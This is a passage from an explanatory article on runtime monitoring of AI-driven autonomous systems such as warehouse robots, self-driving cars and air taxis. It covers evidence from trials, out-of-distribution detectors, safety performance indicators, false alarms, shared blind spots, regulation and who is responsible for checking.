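If an operator hides 300 dummies in the hall, one at a time, and the check finds them all, the operator can therefore claim that the check misses fewer than one in 100. If it misses one, the rule no longer applies, and the operator would need about 470 trials to support the same claim.

For the hall itself, the rule has to allow for missed detections. If the camera detects only half of the people, 300 hours without a detection show that the chance of someone being present in any hour is below 1 in 50, rather than below 1 in 100.

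The trials also have to be alike, so a change in the environment makes old evidence less relevant. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much the old evidence still counts. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city without failure in winter, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in summer. Weather and traffic data make the assessor 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter tests add less and less.

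The method deliberately uses the least favourable assumptions that fit the assessor's beliefs, so other methods might give the winter tests more credit. But the change in the example is favourable. An unfavourable change, such as a warehouse adding a night shift, makes it more likely that someone is in the hall, and years of quiet nights before the change would provide almost no evidence of safety after it.

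*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 paper, concludes that missing detail in operating data limits which claims an assessor can justify. For example, if a farm robot's log records only total hours, an assessor can't tell from it whether the robot worked during the harvest.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors for AI systems detect inputs that differ from the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. For example, a system trained on daylight photographs might reject a photograph taken at night. Most of these monitors use the model's own signals, such as low confidence or unusual activity inside the network.

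Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these signals are the wrong evidence. A model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat or dog, because it never had to learn to tell aeroplanes from animals. In one experiment, they trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Given a picture of a dog and one of a familiar kind, a standard detector rated the dog as less familiar only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models and more data did not remove the underlying problem.

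*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of monitor for software that finds runways in simulated images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain. A second checked the images for unusual brightness, colour, contrast or edges, as in the DLR tests. A third checked for unusual activity inside the model. The table scales the results to 1,000 images and adds the error rate in the images that each monitor let through.

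| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 46 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 41 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Unusual activity in the model | 40 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 97 errors, almost half of the total, by rejecting about 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 82. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better ones may exist, but they acknowledge that these produce too many false alarms for safety-critical use. On deliberately spoiled images, the check for unusual images was much better at catching errors. With heavy noise it rejected every image, which is safe as long as the pilot can land without the software.

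Monitoring for missed people has worked better when the monitor learns from the detector's actual mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a widely used detector that found 64.3 per cent of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. When standard checks for unfamiliar inputs were used to reject some of the images, the detector found at most 65.5 per cent of the people in the rest. The researchers then trained a monitor on examples in which the detector had missed someone. This monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a separate vision model given the same image, and rejects the image if they do not match. In the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people.

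Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded pictures, in which the detector is more likely to miss someone. The monitor also helped less in rain, snow and fog, where the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Even in ordinary photographs that passed the check, the detector missed about one person in six.

Familiar input is weak evidence that nobody is there, because an image of an empty aisle looks exactly like an image of an aisle where a worker is hidden behind a pallet, and both look like the training data. The same problem limits age prediction for chatbots. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detectors of unfamiliar inputs as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the surroundings, the flow of data and the model's results.

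### Safety performance indicators

Runtime monitors detect problems within seconds, but some failures become visible only over months and across many machines. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators to find these failures. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to correct the system or the safety argument.

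*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) separates safety performance indicators from ordinary performance figures such as ride quality. Leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect, can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, measure harm that has already happened. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) says that indicators also help check whether the assumptions in a safety case are valid.

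The obvious way to check an absence assumption is to count the people found where nobody should be. Suppose the warehouse's safety case puts the chance of someone being present at 1 in 100,000 per hour. If that is right, the chance of even one sighting in a 720-hour month is about 0.7 per cent, so finding a single cleaner in the hall should be enough to reopen the safety case. If the night manager sends the cleaner home and tells no one, that evidence is lost.

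Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how to update a safety case with such data. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

belief = r/(r+s+2), disbelief = s/(r+s+2), uncertainty = 2/(r+s+2)

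In tests, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. After so many tests, one more miss would lower the belief by only 0.0004. To keep a long average from hiding a recent problem, Herd and Heinemann add an immediate penalty when an indicator crosses its threshold. They also suggest that old evidence may need less weight when new data arrives rarely.

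The method was tested in a simulator, which records the position of every cone. On a real road, there is no complete record to show which cones the car missed. A company that wants to count missed pedestrians therefore needs a second source, such as another organization's cameras or people who review recordings. School bus cameras in Austin provided a second source for Waymo.

The check on the environment needs its own indicators to show whether it is working. In an example about automated trucks, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks down the claim that a truck responds safely when it leaves its operational design domain. The truck has to measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside the limits, and carry out a suitable response. One proposed indicator is how often the truck fails to detect heavy snow.

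Once an indicator shows that an assumption is false, engineers have to find everything that relied on it. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes software that links each element of the environment to the safety requirements that depend on it. If a firm wants to use its warehouse vehicle on a public road, engineers can use the shared category "Humans at Risk" to get from the rules for warehouse staff to the questions they need to ask about pedestrians. But the software can follow only the links that someone recorded, so it would not have found Uber's assumption about jaywalkers, which nobody had listed among the car's operating limits.

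### False alarms and unsafe stops

A monitor that checks a hall once a second makes 25,200 checks in a seven-hour night. If one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, the robot will stop about 25 times a night. Staff would probably switch the monitor off within a week. This would resemble the practical drift that preceded the Black Hawk shootdown.

Requiring two detections in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in 40 nights if errors in successive checks were independent. A warm pipe that looks like a person to the monitor would still cause a false alarm every time. The change also makes the monitor slower and less sensitive. If it detects a person in 90 per cent of single checks, it will detect them twice in a row only 81 per cent of the time, again assuming independence.

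False alarms can themselves be dangerous. Torens and colleagues point out that an air taxi that wrongly detects people on the landing pad can hover or fly to another pad, but only while it has somewhere else to land. An attacker who triggered false detections at several pads at once could leave the taxi with nowhere safe to land.

Monitors can also switch back and forth near a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that repeatedly crosses the edge of its domain without detecting it. If a fault occurs while the vehicle is outside, nobody can be sure it can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (a controlled response such as pulling over). Separate limits for leaving and returning would reduce the switching. For example, a drone that has to stop using its person detector above 50 metres might resume using it only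 after descending to 45.

Stopping is not always the safest response. The Cruise car, for example, pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how a system stops after a fault affects safety. It is often better to reduce the system's abilities gradually before it reaches the limit of its intended environment.

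Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car following another at a distance that is safe on a dry road but becomes too short when it starts to rain, without any error by the driver or the software. The car can drop back, but that takes time. The paper therefore limits how long the car may take to become safe again and specifies how much braking it must have in reserve. If the car meets both requirements, it may continue. Otherwise, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

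In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues (2024) propose shrinking the domain when part of the system fails. A vehicle with weak brakes could keep driving at a lower speed. Braking distance is v²/2a, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, so a vehicle that has lost half its braking power must slow to about 71 per cent of its former speed to stop in the same distance. A warehouse robot with a dirty camera could also slow down, which shortens the separation distance it needs and gives a person more time to move away.

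### Monitors that share the system's blind spots

In the DLR flights, the person detector, both monitors and the safety switch ran on one computer, so a crash could have disabled the detector and the monitors together. The researchers left out the independent hardware that certification would require because they wanted to test how filtering affects performance.

In the calculation above, checks that share a weakness count as fewer looks than they appear to be. Two cameras on the same pole can both miss someone behind a shelf. Two programs that learned from the same photographs can both miss a person lying on the floor if none of the photographs showed one. In the runway experiment, the monitor inside the model worked poorly on spoiled images because the spoiling also disturbed the signals it relied on. The separate vision model in Zimmermann and colleagues' test may have helped because it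 had learned to interpret pictures in a different way.

An operator can test for shared blind spots by recording which test dummies each check misses. If a camera and a floor sensor each miss one dummy in ten, independent checks should both miss the same dummy about once in 100 trials. If both miss it five times in 100, the second check adds much less protection than its success rate suggests.

### What the rules require

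European Union Regulation 2022/1426 already requires the driving system of a fully automated vehicle to detect the limits of its operational design domain, predict when it will leave that domain, and respond when one of the domain's conditions is no longer met.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data about how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk. These duties take effect in stages. The Act does not specify how often to check for people whom the designers assumed to be absent, and many chatbots fall outside its high-risk category.

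Under EASA's aviation guidance, developers should design AI systems that can monitor whether their inputs are within the specified limits and similar to the training data. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta) describes supervision of the environment during operation as mandatory under this guidance. Developers must also record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The DLR flights showed that a system could meet all these requirements and still miss a person on the landing pad.

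### Who should do the checking

| Who checks | What they can see | Incentive | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The site and daily habits | Stopping costs money or delays the mission | Immediate |
| Developer | Code, tests and data from many sites | A reported fault may cost sales | Can change or disable software, if connected |
| Regulator | Company reports and whatever it can demand | Preventing harm, but also avoiding blame for delays | Can suspend permission, often after an investigation |
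| Independent auditor | What a contract or law opens to it | May depend on the client for more work | Usually none |
| Affected people | What happens around them | Their own safety | Usually none |

None of these is enough on its own. The operator can act fastest but has the most to lose from stopping, and the people with the strongest interest in safety usually have no access to the system. Dividing the work is sensible as long as everyone knows who does what. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a standard that requires manufacturers to define the domain and makes operators responsible for staying within it. Mut and colleagues would have a third party control the domain, while the developer determines what the system can do safely. A third party has less reason to widen the domain for profit, but may learn about a new night shift later than the operator.

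An auditor's independence depends on who pays, who chooses the evidence and who can publish the result. An auditor who sees only recordings the developer selected can confirm that the software handled those well, but can't tell whether the developer left out others. Access to raw data, surprise visits and the right to publish would make the audit much stronger. A direct way to reach someone who can stop the system would also help, because a warning in a report may arrive months too late.

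The people affected are often the first to notice that an assumption is false. Villagers know who has returned to a valley, and school staff know when children cross the road. Their reports will include mistakes and sometimes deliberate false alarms, so an operator cannot shut down permanently after every report, but a short pause to check usually causes little disruption. A worker next to a factory robot can press an emergency stop button without proving anything first, whereas Austin's school district could not make Waymo keep its cars off the road even for a few hours a day.
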